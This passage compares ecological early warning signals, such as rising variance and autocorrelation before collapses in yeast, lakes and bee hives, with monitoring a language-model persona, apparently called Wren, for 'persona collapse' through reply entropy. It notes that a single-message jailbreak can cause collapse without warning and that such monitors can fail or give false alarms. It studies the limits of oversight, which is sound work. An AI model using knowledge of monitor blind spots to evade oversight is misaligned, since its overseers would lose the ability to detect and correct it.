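Ecologists have tried for years to predict sudden collapses, such as the loss of a fishery, from fluctuations in a single series of measurements. Their main idea is critical slowing down: as some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances. Each measurement then resembles the one before it more closely (higher autocorrelation), and the effects of disturbances pile up (higher variance). In a simple model where a fraction *φ* of each disturbance remains at the next measurement,

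variance = *σ*² / (1 − *φ*²)

where *σ*² is the variance of the new disturbances. If *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. For Wren, the equivalent would be entropy that swings more widely and takes more turns to settle after a surprising message.

Early warning signals appeared as expected in experiments with yeast and cyanobacteria, and in a lake that researchers pushed towards a sudden change. But *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews many cases in which they would fail. In one model of predators and prey, variance falls before the prey population collapses. In a model food chain, the top predator dies out with no earlier change in variance. Other systems slow down and then change smoothly, without collapsing. An outside shock can also cause a collapse without warning, and a jailbreak in a single message resembles such a shock.

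Whether a signal appears can also depend on what researchers measure. In another model in the review, the signals appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when random disturbances affected juveniles alone. Boettiger and colleagues conclude that researchers need to know what kind of transition to expect before choosing a signal, because the same signal can indicate danger in one system and safety in another. Nobody has established what kind of transition persona collapse is.

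A study of honey bees shows that a signal can exist without being useful. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that mathematical models of a colony slow down before collapse. In simulations, however, the signals took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant, and a single year of data gave no lasting signal. A conversation of 100 turns provides only 100 entropy values, one per reply.

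They then examined temperatures from ten real hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, but also rose in hives that survived. The table shows how well each measure's trend separated the two groups.

| Measure | AUROC, daily averages | AUROC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
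| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain average did better than the measures drawn from theory, but with only ten hives, these figures are very uncertain. Temperature is also an imperfect guide to a colony's strength, since in some hives it stayed stable while the colony shrank. Entropy may be a similarly imperfect guide to the strength of a persona.

Proverbio and colleagues suggest that even an imperfect alert could help a beekeeper who gets it a month early and can take preventive action. But the alarm based on average temperature in the 20-minute readings eventually went off in all ten hives when set to the threshold that best separated the surviving colonies from the others. A beekeeper who acted on it would have treated every colony, including the five that survived.
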